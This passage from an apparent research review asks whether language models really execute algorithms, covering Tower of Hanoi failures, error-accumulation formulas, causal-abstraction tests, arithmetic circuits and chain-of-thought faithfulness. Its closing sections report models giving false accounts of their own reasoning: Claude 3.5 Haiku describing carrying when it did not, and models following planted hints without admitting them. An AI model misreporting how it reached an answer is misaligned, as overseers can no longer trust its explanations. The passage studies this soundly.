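People also disagree about how many people the boat held in the river puzzle. The main text of the first version specified a three-person boat for the larger puzzles, which makes them impossible to solve with six or more pairs. A passage in its appendix suggested that this boat was only for up to five pairs, so some readers wondered whether the researchers had used a four-person boat for more than five. The revised version says that six pairs need a four-person boat, that this changes the character of the puzzle, and that the tests now stop at five pairs. It doesn't settle which boat the models originally had.

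The impossible river-crossing cases make little difference to the conclusion, because most models had already failed at three pairs. But those failures are poor evidence about algorithmic execution, because the models were given no procedure and had to search for a solution. The researcher who reran the Hanoi test noticed that models seemed to do much better on three pairs when the puzzle had one of its traditional names, such as "missionaries and cannibals". If that holds up, it supports the critics more than the impossible cases did, because it suggests that the models were partly remembering a solution.

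Lawsen's success in getting models to write short programs shows that they can state the procedure, which refutes the claim that they don't know the algorithm. But a program for the Tower of Hanoi is about ten lines long however many disks there are, and the computer that runs it makes all 32,767 moves for fifteen disks. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to letting a student use software in an integration exam, and they are right that running a program elsewhere does not show that the model can carry out the procedure itself.

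### How small errors add up

Rare, independent errors can ruin most long solutions even when a model has learned the procedure. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 1,023 moves, without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time (0.999^1023). To have an even chance with fifteen disks, it would need an accuracy of about 99.998 per cent per move, or one mistake in roughly 47,000 moves.

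A constant error rate does not explain the Apple results, however. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50, which would require a constant error rate of about 2 per cent per move. At that rate, between a third and a half of five-disk solutions, which take 31 moves, should have contained a mistake, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks.

The structure of the puzzle makes Claude's mistakes even stranger. Moving twelve disks to the third peg requires first moving eleven to the second, which requires first moving ten to the third. The shortest twelve-disk solution therefore begins with the entire ten-disk solution. So when Claude's first error came at an earlier move with twelve disks than with ten, it failed at a move that it made correctly in the smaller puzzle. A model that had memorized those opening moves should not fail there, and neither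 should one that follows the rule with rare slips. Claude may have worked less carefully when the prompt mentioned twelve disks, which would fit the shorter chains of thought.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the collapse. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model can write a wrong move even when it gives the right one a higher probability. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. Random choice was therefore not the main cause. The network may sometimes give a wrong move the highest probability.

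A better way to tell a missing algorithm from ordinary errors is to show the model a position from the middle of a long solution and ask for only the next move. A model that has only memorized the solutions for small towers should often fail, particularly when a large disk has to move, and should repeat the same mistakes when asked again. A model that has learned the rule but sometimes misapplies it should nearly always be right, and its mistakes should be scattered, so a vote among several answers should remove most of them.

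A claim that accuracy "collapsed to zero" also needs care when it is based on 25 attempts. A model that solves 11 per cent of puzzles still has about a 5 per cent chance of failing all 25, so 25 failures aren't enough to distinguish a complete collapse from a steep decline.

### Carrying out a plan that somebody else supplies

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed planning from the task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. They then gave the model words one at a time, and it had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total.

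When answering without a chain of thought, all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The models' accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When they corrected all the mistakes, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more mistakes they inserted, the more new ones the models made. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a network trained to continue text may follow a record full of errors with more errors. The Qwen3 reasoning models did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

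The researchers then named many words at once and looked for the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even the largest models failed beyond six words. With one, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. The formula for independent errors shows how small the underlying difference may be. If s is the required success rate and p the accuracy per step, the longest task a model can do is

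H = ln s / ln p

For a task success rate of s = 0.8, Claude's 432 steps correspond to an accuracy of about 99.95 per cent per step, and GPT-5's 2,176 to about 99.99 per cent. Reducing errors from one in 1,900 steps to one in 9,800 therefore makes the possible task five times as long. The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes a constant error rate, and the researchers found that error rates can change during a task.

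Sinha and colleagues conclude that people have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that models cannot reason, but it doesn't answer the claim that they cannot execute algorithms. GPT-5's result is a better answer because, on the behavioural reading, it refutes the claim that no language model can carry out a simple procedure for 2,000 steps without tools. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge one weakness, that a model can add the numbers in a sum in any order, whereas each Hanoi move depends on the position left by the one before.

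### Errors that build up

A sharp fall in accuracy may also come from many small errors inside the network. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that a network's attention heads are always slightly inaccurate when a text contains many similar tokens. The model writes a wrong token once the total of these inaccuracies crosses a threshold.

They describe the total error as a vector with q components, where q is roughly the number of ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong. Each component has a normal distribution whose standard deviation grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The chance of a completely correct answer is the chance that the vector stays shorter than the threshold. In general this gives an incomplete gamma function, but for q = 2 it simplifies to

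accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures how noisy the model is. The table compares this with a constant error rate, choosing r = 1/10,000 so that both give the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length of task | Constant error rate | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

When errors build up, the model is almost perfect on short tasks but gets worse quickly as tasks get longer. On a graph, this looks a lot like a collapse, even though the procedure is the same at length 200 as at length 50.

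Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all of which reasoned before answering. The eight tasks included reversing lists, arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi. In one task, the model repeatedly multiplied a number by one given value and added another, a simple case of function composition. The formula fitted this task and most of the others well, while a constant error rate did not fit the data. Raju and Netrapalli therefore offer their account as an alternative both to a "collapse of reasoning" and to the view of Dziri and colleagues that transformers can't compose functions.

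The fit is good evidence that a steep fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the algorithm. It is weaker evidence for this mechanism, because the researchers chose r and q separately for each model and task, and a version in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well. The formula also failed completely on one task until they modified it. They found some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic, which is partly what the critics say. A stricter test would estimate r and q from short problems and use them to predict accuracy on long ones.

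### The Deterministic Horizon

Others think that the errors set a hard limit. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper from June, proposes that the chance of an error at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ measures how quickly it rises, and L is the effective length of the text that the model can use. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of completing d steps correctly is roughly e^(−ε₀d − γd²/2L). Doubling the number of steps doubles the first term in the exponent and quadruples the second, so accuracy eventually falls much faster than it would at a constant error rate. The horizon is the number of steps beyond which the paper recommends handing the work to a tool. One contributor discloses ties to companies that may have a commercial interest in such tools.

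The formula assumes that errors become steadily more likely with depth. Sinha and colleagues found such a rise in models that answered directly, but the reasoning models they tested did not show self-conditioning, one of its causes. According to a longer text from May 2026 with the same main title, the limit also applies to a single chain of thought, and a system that makes many attempts can do better.

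The two texts give different formulas for the horizon, and at most one can be right as a general law. In the June paper, the horizon is proportional to the square root of the network's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). The May text gives it as 2.74 × ln(layers) × √ln(width), which comes to about 26 steps for GPT-2 Large and 27 for Llama-2 7B, close to the measured values. If a network like GPT-2 Large became four times as wide, its horizon would double under the first formula but grow by only about 9 per cent under the second.

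The May formula also predicts poorly outside the models it was fitted to. It predicts a horizon of about 39 steps for a network with 100 layers and a width of 16,384, but DeepSeek-R1 had already added more than 100 numbers in a row, and GPT-5 more than 2,000. A defender could say that those additions don't count as steps, but would then have to define a step before the next test. The formula may be quite accurate for older models that imitate a few worked examples, but it seems to be wrong as a limit on language models in general.

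### A million moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error-free solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model working alone would need to be about 99.99993 per cent accurate on each move to have even odds of completing the puzzle without an error. The solution instead came from a system called MAKER, which divides the task into small steps, asks a model about each step several times and takes a vote.

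Majority voting is very effective if errors are independent. A model that gets one move in a hundred wrong has effectively no chance of making a million correct moves. If a majority of nine separate answers decides each move, the vote is wrong only when at least five answers are wrong, which happens about once in 80 million moves. The chance of a flawless million-move solution is then almost 99 per cent. Voting would fail if the model consistently misunderstood some kind of position, because all nine answers would be wrong together.

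The result is therefore strong evidence that the model could produce the correct next step, even for a very tall tower. It doesn't show that a model can carry out the whole procedure on its own, since the surrounding software divided up the work and corrected mistakes. The result refutes the claim about algorithmic execution only if the claim covers a model combined with such software.

The researchers accept that a short program would solve the puzzle more easily. They chose it because it is convenient for developing methods for long tasks, including tasks that nobody can write a program for.

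Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had asked a model for a few moves at a time, without a vote, and this was not enough, though they ran only ten trials at each size.

### Multiplication with the steps laid out

In Zhang's multiplication experiment, three models also received the method. Their prompts broke each problem into partial products, one for each digit of the second number, followed by column-by-column addition. The models could not use tools or correct themselves.

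| Model | Two 5-digit numbers | Two 10-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 of 20 correct | 0 of 21 correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 20 correct | 0 of 20 correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 of 20 correct | 0 of 20 correct |

The method helped with the shorter numbers. Without it, Claude solved 10.5 per cent of the five-digit problems, and the other two models solved none. With ten digits, Claude still got 95 to 100 per cent of the intermediate steps right, but it made a mistake in the final addition every time.

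The greater number of digits in longer problems can't fully explain Claude's lower accuracy on them. Adding the partial products involves about 30 digits for two five-digit numbers and about 110 for two ten-digit numbers. Claude's perfect score on the shorter problems suggests a true success rate of at least 86 per cent. If each digit carried the same risk of error, Claude should have got at least 58 per cent of the longer additions right, or about 12 out of 20.

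The steps were harder in the longer addition, where a column can contain ten digits and a large carry, than in the shorter one, where a column contains at most five digits. A decomposition that requires adding ten digits at once is not perfect for a system that finds this difficult, so the failure does not show, as Zhang takes it to, that execution breaks down even with a perfect decomposition. Zhang could have asked the models to add the partial products two at a time, so that every column had two digits and a small carry however long the numbers were. If Claude had still failed every time, the case for a missing procedure would be much stronger.

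Zhang also reports that these models use a calculator when allowed to, and then get perfect scores. Like Lawsen's programs, those scores do not show that the model can do the multiplication itself.

### A refutation criterion for algorithmic execution

A critic could make the behavioural claim refutable by writing:

> No language model released before 2027 can reliably carry out the Tower of Hanoi procedure without tools. The testers give the model the procedure and a random legal position, and the model must write every move to finish the tower. It must do this in one answer of at most 60,000 tokens, including its chain of thought. To refute the claim, a model must solve at least half of 200 puzzles without a mistake at each size from five to eleven disks.

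Random starting positions prevent a model from reciting the standard solution. It must instead use a slightly more general procedure, in which it finds the largest disk that is out of place, moves the smaller disks out of the way, moves the large disk, and repeats. Eleven disks never need more than 2,047 moves, which take about 20,500 tokens to list, so a model can write the list twice and have nearly 20,000 tokens left. To solve half the largest puzzles, a model must get roughly 99.95 per cent of moves right, which is about the accuracy Claude 4 Sonnet achieved on the much easier task of adding numbers.

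The testers should also ask for single moves from the same positions, record where the first mistake in each attempt occurs, and count refusals separately. If a model gets the single moves right but fails on whole puzzles, the claim can be defended only as one about reliability over long tasks. If it gets single moves wrong more often as the tower grows, that is much better evidence that it doesn't have the procedure. A refusal to write the list of moves doesn't refute the claim, but it isn't evidence that the model would have made a mistake either.

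The reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested would probably have failed this test at eight disks. GPT-5's results on long sums suggest that a newer model might pass, but they aren't proof because the sums are easier. Even the experiments that Raju and Netrapalli published in 2026 used models from 2025, so they can't show how a model released this year would do.

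## Algorithmic execution judged by internal mechanism

A table of the sums of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 gives the same answers on those pairs as an electronic adder, so a test limited to those pairs can't tell the two apart. Testing pairs outside the table would distinguish them, but even a system that gets every sum right may be using any of several procedures. For example, people can add from the right and carry, or add from the left and go back to correct earlier digits, and both methods work for every pair of numbers.

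On the mechanistic reading of the claim, a system executes an algorithm only if the algorithm's steps take place inside it. When a language model adds two numbers, nothing inside it is labelled as the carry, so researchers first have to decide what would make some of its billions of internal numbers count as the carry. Philosophers faced the same problem when they asked whether the brain runs a program.

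### Putnam's rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. David Chalmers sets out the argument and then criticises it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). On Putnam's argument, a rock runs a program that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. Let s₁ to s₇ be its conditions during the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. If A means "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B means "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, as the program requires. The same kind of definition works for any other sequence.

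John Searle made a similar claim about his wall, which he said would count as running the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation.

Putnam made a weaker claim about programs that take input. He argued that any system that gives the right output for each input runs every program that would give those outputs. This claim is the one that matters for language models because, if it were true, the mechanistic reading would be equivalent to the behavioural one.

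Chalmers replied that a system must do more than pass through the right states once. If it were in state A, it would have to go to state B, however it came to be in A. The rock fails this requirement, because if the weather had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have been in a condition on neither list. A program also usually has states that a particular run never reaches, and Putnam's mapping doesn't specify what the rock would do in those.

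Chalmers then showed that his own requirement is too weak. He compares two machines that always output 0. One does only that, while the other first checks whether the input is prime and ignores the result. If someone adds a dial and a record of all past inputs to the first machine, it runs the second machine's program under a suitable mapping, including the counterfactuals. So Chalmers also requires the program's state to have several parts that occupy separate regions of the physical system and can vary independently. To meet this requirement, a fake version of a program with three parts has to triple in size at every step, which makes it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps.

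In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop answers that over a finite period every open system still goes through the same sequence of states as any given run of a program. Chalmers accepts that a rock can match a single run. The disagreement matters much less for arithmetic than for consciousness. One may doubt that a person's experience depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, but the claim that a model can add is about how it would handle sums it hasn't been given.

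### Swapping one quantity inside a network

Researchers can run a neural network on an input, overwrite some of its internal numbers and see what comes out. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a test of whether a network implements a particular algorithm.

Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it adds x and y first, stores the result at some place in the network, and then adds z. To test this, researchers would do the following:

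1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and copy the numbers at the place that supposedly holds x + y.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite that place with the copy.

If the hypothesis is right, the place holds 4 + 5 = 9 after this swap, which is called an interchange intervention. The network should then add the original z, which is 3, and output 12, the wrong answer to both sums.

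One swap is not enough, however. With these inputs the output would also be 12 if the place held x + z or y + z. A different second input separates the possibilities:

| What the place holds | Output after swapping from (4, 5, 6) | Output after swapping from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

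Researchers therefore make many swaps and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's ÷ all swaps tried

The test compares the network's output after a change with the output the algorithm would give after the same change. An accuracy of 100 per cent means that the algorithm describes the network exactly, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), and a lower figure shows how closely it approximates the network. The general theory behind the test is called causal abstraction because it treats the algorithm as a simplified causal description of the network.

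Each swap tests a counterfactual of the kind Chalmers asked for, such as "if the partial sum had been 9, the output would have been 12". The method is also stricter than showing that x + y can be read off the network's internal state, because that information could be present without affecting the answer.

Networks typically spread a quantity across many artificial neurons, which also store other things. Researchers usually deal with this by rotating the coordinates in which they describe the internal state, so that the quantity lines up with particular coordinates. A training procedure searches for the rotation that makes the swaps work best.

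Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, with perfect accuracy. In the early layers they could swap each number separately, and by the last layer they could swap only the complete sum. If the network first added x and y and then added z, some layer in between should hold x + y and z. But swapping a partial sum didn't reach full accuracy at any layer. The best partial sum was x + y, probably because the model reads from left to right and can't use z when it processes y. The two-step algorithm therefore describes this network only roughly, even though the network never gives a wrong answer.

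The hypothesis that the network simply stores x + y + z scored 100 per cent at every layer. This result is almost uninformative, because any network that adds correctly must hold enough information to determine the sum. High accuracy is informative only if the proposed algorithm has intermediate steps that could have been wrong. Pîslar and colleagues found that they could describe the network more accurately by assigning different algorithms to different inputs, but more accurate descriptions covered fewer inputs.

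### Adding by rotation

The clearest example of an algorithm inside a transformer comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In their task the count starts again at 113, so 100 + 20 is 7.

Their network turned each number into an angle. Let θ(a) be the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of starting again at zero. The network can get the cosine of the combined angle from quantities that it has for each number separately, because

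cos(θ(a) + θ(b)) = cos θ(a) cos θ(b) − sin θ(a) sin θ(b)

A network trained on modular addition gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(θ(a) + θ(b) − θ(c)), where θ(x) is an angle proportional to x. The score is highest when c is the correct sum. With a single frequency, several wrong answers score nearly as well, so the network adds up the scores from a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the network's weights and activations, and confirmed it by removing particular frequencies and checking the effect on the answers.

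The network first memorized the training examples, then gradually built the rotation method while the memorized answers were still there, and finally lost the memorized answers. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only during the last stage. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the components responsible had formed before the jump, but interference from the memorized solution had limited their effect. Anyone who looked only at the answers would have wrongly concluded that the network contained no algorithm until the jump.

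Networks learned modular multiplication, but their method at first looked much less orderly. When researchers analyzed it in terms of the same frequencies, they found nearly all of them at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the researchers had been using the wrong coordinates. On a clock with 7 hours, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵, so multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, or 5. In coordinates based on these exponents, the network has only a few frequencies, and it multiplies by adding. Researchers may therefore fail to find an algorithm because of how they chose to describe the network, so a critic has to defend that choice as another auxiliary assumption.

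### Addition in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report that three general-purpose language models represent each number as a point on a helix. As the number grows, the point moves steadily in one direction while also going round in circles. To add a and b, the model they describe in most detail uses the feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 to combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it.

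The helix for a + b has nine parameters, yet at some layers it fits the model's internal state better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. Inserting the helix into the network also affects the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this compelling evidence that the models add by rotation. It is good evidence of how the models store the sum but weaker evidence of how they compute it, since a network could compute the sum another way and then store it on a helix.

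Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded instead, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found that many individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result that falls in a certain range or has certain digits. One neuron in layer 30 mainly promotes the answers 5, 05 and 005, and they classify it under both kinds of pattern. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its pattern more likely, and the correct answer becomes the most likely because it fits the most patterns.

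The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could implement an independent rule of thumb, or it could depend on a helix that goes round once every ten numbers. Replacing the helix for a + b with the helix for a different sum would help to show which. If the neurons depend on the helix, they should all switch to the new sum together.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the answer at about 92, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

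This tracing is less direct than an interchange intervention. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) explains that tracing follows the calculation through a "replacement model", which replaces parts of the original model with easier-to-read components. The replacement only approximates the original, so the researchers treat these paths as hypotheses and check them by altering the original model.

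### What counts as an algorithm

An algorithm for addition doesn't have to be the one taught in school. Computers, for example, add in binary. Claude uses two paths, one that estimates the sum and one that finds its last digit, and this is a good procedure for two-digit numbers. It gives the exact answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, because only one number that close to the estimate has the right last digit.

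It also doesn't matter that part of the method relies on memory. The last-digit path has to associate 6 and 9 with 5, but a child doing column addition also relies on a memorized table of 100 single-digit sums. However, the child can use the same table for numbers of any length, and Claude's method does not extend this way. Estimating the sum of two 20-digit numbers to within 5 requires nearly all of the sum's digits, which is hardly easier than finding the exact sum.

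A bag of heuristics can therefore amount to an algorithm over a limited range. If the heuristics together always produce the right answer, even for sums the model has not memorized, it is hard to see what they lack. The title *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* is fair if "algorithm" means one method for numbers of every length, but too strong if a method for numbers up to 1,000 counts.

### When several explanations fit

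Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a network's behaviour has only one mechanistic explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to check every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation passed. Different parts of the network could reproduce its behaviour, and several algorithms passed the causal tests. A single algorithm could also match different parts of the same network.

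Chalmers points out that two different descriptions of the same machine can both be correct, because a computer can run several programs at once and one program can run on top of another. *The Discrete-Log Clock* describes multiplication and addition in the same network without contradiction. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings had led to seemingly different circuits for modular addition, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that they share. But if two descriptions imply different results for a swap that nobody has tried, at most one is right, and researchers need to try the swap.

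*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more serious problem. Causal abstraction doesn't limit researchers to rotating the coordinates. The paper proves that if they may use any reversible mapping, however complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions every network implements every algorithm that gives the same outputs. This is a modern form of Putnam's argument that even a rock implements every finite automaton.

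They also showed that this can happen in practice. In one of their tasks, which was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to", they trained a flexible mapping to match untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for the task. The interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent, even though these models can't complete the sentences. The match must therefore have come from the mapping, which only needed the network to keep different sentences distinguishable.

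The simplest answer is to allow only rotations and other linear mappings, which avoid this problem. Sutter and colleagues object that networks may store some quantities nonlinearly, and that a linear search would miss these. Researchers have found one such case in small networks that repeat sequences of symbols. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that nobody has yet found a nonlinearly stored quantity with a confirmed causal role in a large language model trained on ordinary text. So for now, the restriction to linear mappings may not exclude much, though the search methods make linear cases easier to find.

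Geiger, Harding and Icard accept part of the triviality result. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a very strange mapping, and they think this may be explanation enough for one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But researchers nearly always want to know what the network will do with new inputs too, and a mapping unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to help them predict that. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) found that the language model Alpaca, when deciding whether a price lies between two limits, seems to check each limit separately. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that when later researchers changed the task, for example by giving the price in Turkish lira, checking whether the model still used the same internal quantities helped predict whether it would answer correctly.

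Sutter and colleagues' results suggest another safeguard. As a language model's training progressed, a simpler mapping was enough for perfect accuracy. Testers can therefore try the same kind of mapping on the trained network and on an untrained copy. If it works equally well on both, its success is not evidence that the trained network has learned the algorithm. This comparison doesn't set an exact limit on the mapping's complexity, but it would have shown that the 100 per cent score was not evidence of a learned algorithm.

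### Zhang's reading of circuits

Zhang accepts most of these experimental findings but thinks researchers have misread them. Zhang argues that apparent arithmetic circuits are "sophisticated pattern coordination". A component might respond to multiplication problems, and removing it might impair the model's multiplication, even if the component only recognizes those problems and doesn't do any multiplying.

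Removing a component can show that a model needs it to add, but not that it does the adding, because it might only recognize that the problem is an addition. This objection is much weaker against interchange interventions, which have to produce a particular wrong answer. If swapping one component changes the answer to 1 + 2 + 3 from 6 to 13, and other swaps also give the sums that the algorithm predicts, then the component is doing more than recognizing an addition problem.

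Finding pattern detectors in a language model doesn't show that it lacks an algorithm, because coordinated pattern detectors can carry out an algorithm. An electronic adder, for example, consists of logic gates that each only detect a pattern in their inputs. The part that works out the carry outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1.

Zhang's other main argument is that circuits depend on the accidents of training. Even when a network's overall method seems stable, the attention heads that carry it out can change during training. But Chalmers mentions computers with virtual memory, which move stored values around while a program runs, and nobody thinks the program stops being an algorithm when this happens. Evidence that the method itself changes from one kind of input to another would support Zhang, and Pîslar and colleagues found this to some extent in GPT-2.

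Zhang proposes tests that could settle the matter. A component that carries out addition should do the same job for "3 + 5", "three plus five" and "add 3 and 5", even when the prompt includes irrelevant clauses or the order changes. Researchers should also predict what a component does from its structure, before they see when it becomes active, and publish their failed predictions along with the successful ones. These are good tests, and few studies of circuits meet all of them.

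Zhang writes that components which seem to track arithmetic fail when numbers appear in unexpected formats, but cites no experiment for this. The papers behind Anthropic's post give some evidence against it, reporting that a component involved in adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one such text, the model had to work out the year of a journal issue from its volume number. Zhang asks for this kind of change in surface form, but also warns against picking examples after seeing when a component is active, as the researchers did here.

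Zhang also suggests that algorithms which generalize beyond their training "may be architecturally impossible in current transformers". The modular-addition network counts against this if generalizing to new pairs of familiar numbers is enough, since it correctly added pairs it had not seen in training. Zhang could reply that it had seen every number, and that a real algorithm would handle new numbers as well. That is a reasonable standard, but this task can't test it, because addition modulo 113 uses only 113 numbers. Zhang expects orderly circuits to disappear once a network trains on varied text, but if Kantamneni and Tegmark are right about the helices, three language models trained on ordinary text are counterexamples.

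### Naming the mechanism in advance

A critic who hasn't named a mechanism can dismiss whatever researchers find, and researchers can cheat by trying mappings until one fits. To prevent both, the two sides could agree on a claim such as this:

One claim is that no language model released before 2027 and trained mainly on ordinary text adds by working out carries. To refute it, testers must find a part of a model's internal state that holds the carry from the units column when the model adds without a chain of thought. They may choose one layer, apply a rotation and select at most 64 dimensions, fitting these choices on three-digit sums written in numerals. They then swap this part between sums with different carries. In at least 95 per cent of 2,000 new swaps, the answer must change by exactly ten, in the direction that column addition predicts. Without refitting, this must also happen at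 least 90 per cent of the time for six-digit numbers and for sums written in words. The same search must fail in an untrained copy of the network.

The units column produces a carry of 1 in 36 + 59 but none in 32 + 41. If testers copy the carry value from the second sum into the first, a model that uses column addition should answer 85 instead of 95. The method Anthropic found in Claude has no carry to swap. Swapping in the last-digit result from 32 + 41 should change the last digit to 3 and leave the estimate at about 92, so the answer should be 93. Someone who thinks most models use this method could name it in the claim instead and predict 93.

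The swaps have to be between sums with different carries. Otherwise, about half of them would leave the correct answer unchanged, and a part of the network that does nothing would score about 50 per cent. Using six-digit numbers takes the test beyond memorized cases, since there are 810 billion pairs of them.

Testers also need to set the number of swaps, or a rule for when to stop, before they start. If they check the score as they go and stop when it looks good, they will overestimate it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes statistical methods for this kind of experiment that remain valid no matter when the testers stop.

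If the search fails, the claim is not refuted, but the failure is only weak evidence that the model has no algorithm for addition. The model may use a different algorithm, or store the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate. A critic who claims that models have no algorithm at all would have to let opponents name any procedure beforehand, subject to the same limits on the mapping and the same tests on longer numbers.

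Only people who can overwrite a model's internal state can run such a test. For Claude or ChatGPT, that means staff at Anthropic or OpenAI and anyone those companies give that access, so outsiders have to work with models they can download.

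## Testing faithful reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59, and researchers could tell only because they had traced the addition inside the network. Most answers have no such trace, so researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning matches how it reached the answer by changing the question, the reasoning text or the network and seeing what happens to the answer.

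### Two meanings of "faithful"

People who complain about a model's reasoning may mean that its steps do not follow from one another, or that the steps did not produce the answer. Suppose 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. Asked what share of the population has at least four, a model multiplies 0.3 by 0.24 and answers 7.2 per cent. Its steps are valid, but if it took the answer from a note in the prompt, they do not explain why it gave that answer. A model that gets the multiplication wrong, writes down the mistake and bases its answer on it has reasoned badly but reported its reasoning faithfully.

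Validity is the easier property to test, because anyone can check the steps without knowing anything about the network. Models can write valid steps. In Zhang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 got every ten-digit multiplication wrong but still wrote at least 95 per cent of the intermediate steps correctly.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible explanation, may assume that the explanation describes how the program reached its prediction. If it doesn't, the judge would have been better off with an obviously bad explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not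 grade explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. A test of faithfulness also should not depend on whether the answer is right, because a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation.

They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is much simpler than the process it describes, so it leaves things out and will not match the process on some inputs. Researchers who look for a single counterexample will therefore nearly always find one. The claim "No model's reasoning is perfectly faithful" is probably true, but it applies a standard that nothing could meet, like requiring a competent multiplier never to make a mistake. A useful claim has to specify how faithful the reasoning is, on which tasks and for which models.

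Jacovi and Goldberg list the assumptions behind existing tests without endorsing them. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is false for addition, which a system can do correctly starting from the rightmost or the leftmost digit. Tests that look only at answers can therefore expose some false explanations but cannot confirm every detail of a true one.

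### Planted hints

One way round the problem is to add a known influence on the model's answer to the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The models followed the bias but gave other reasons in their explanations. Later researchers have mostly used plainer hints, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The tester asks each question without a hint, then again with a hint towards a different answer from the one the model first gave. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint was probably a cause, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

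Suppose a tester asks 100 questions, and 40 answers switch to the one the hint suggests. In 10 of those cases, the chain of thought gives the hint as a reason. The acknowledgement rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint did not visibly affect the answers.

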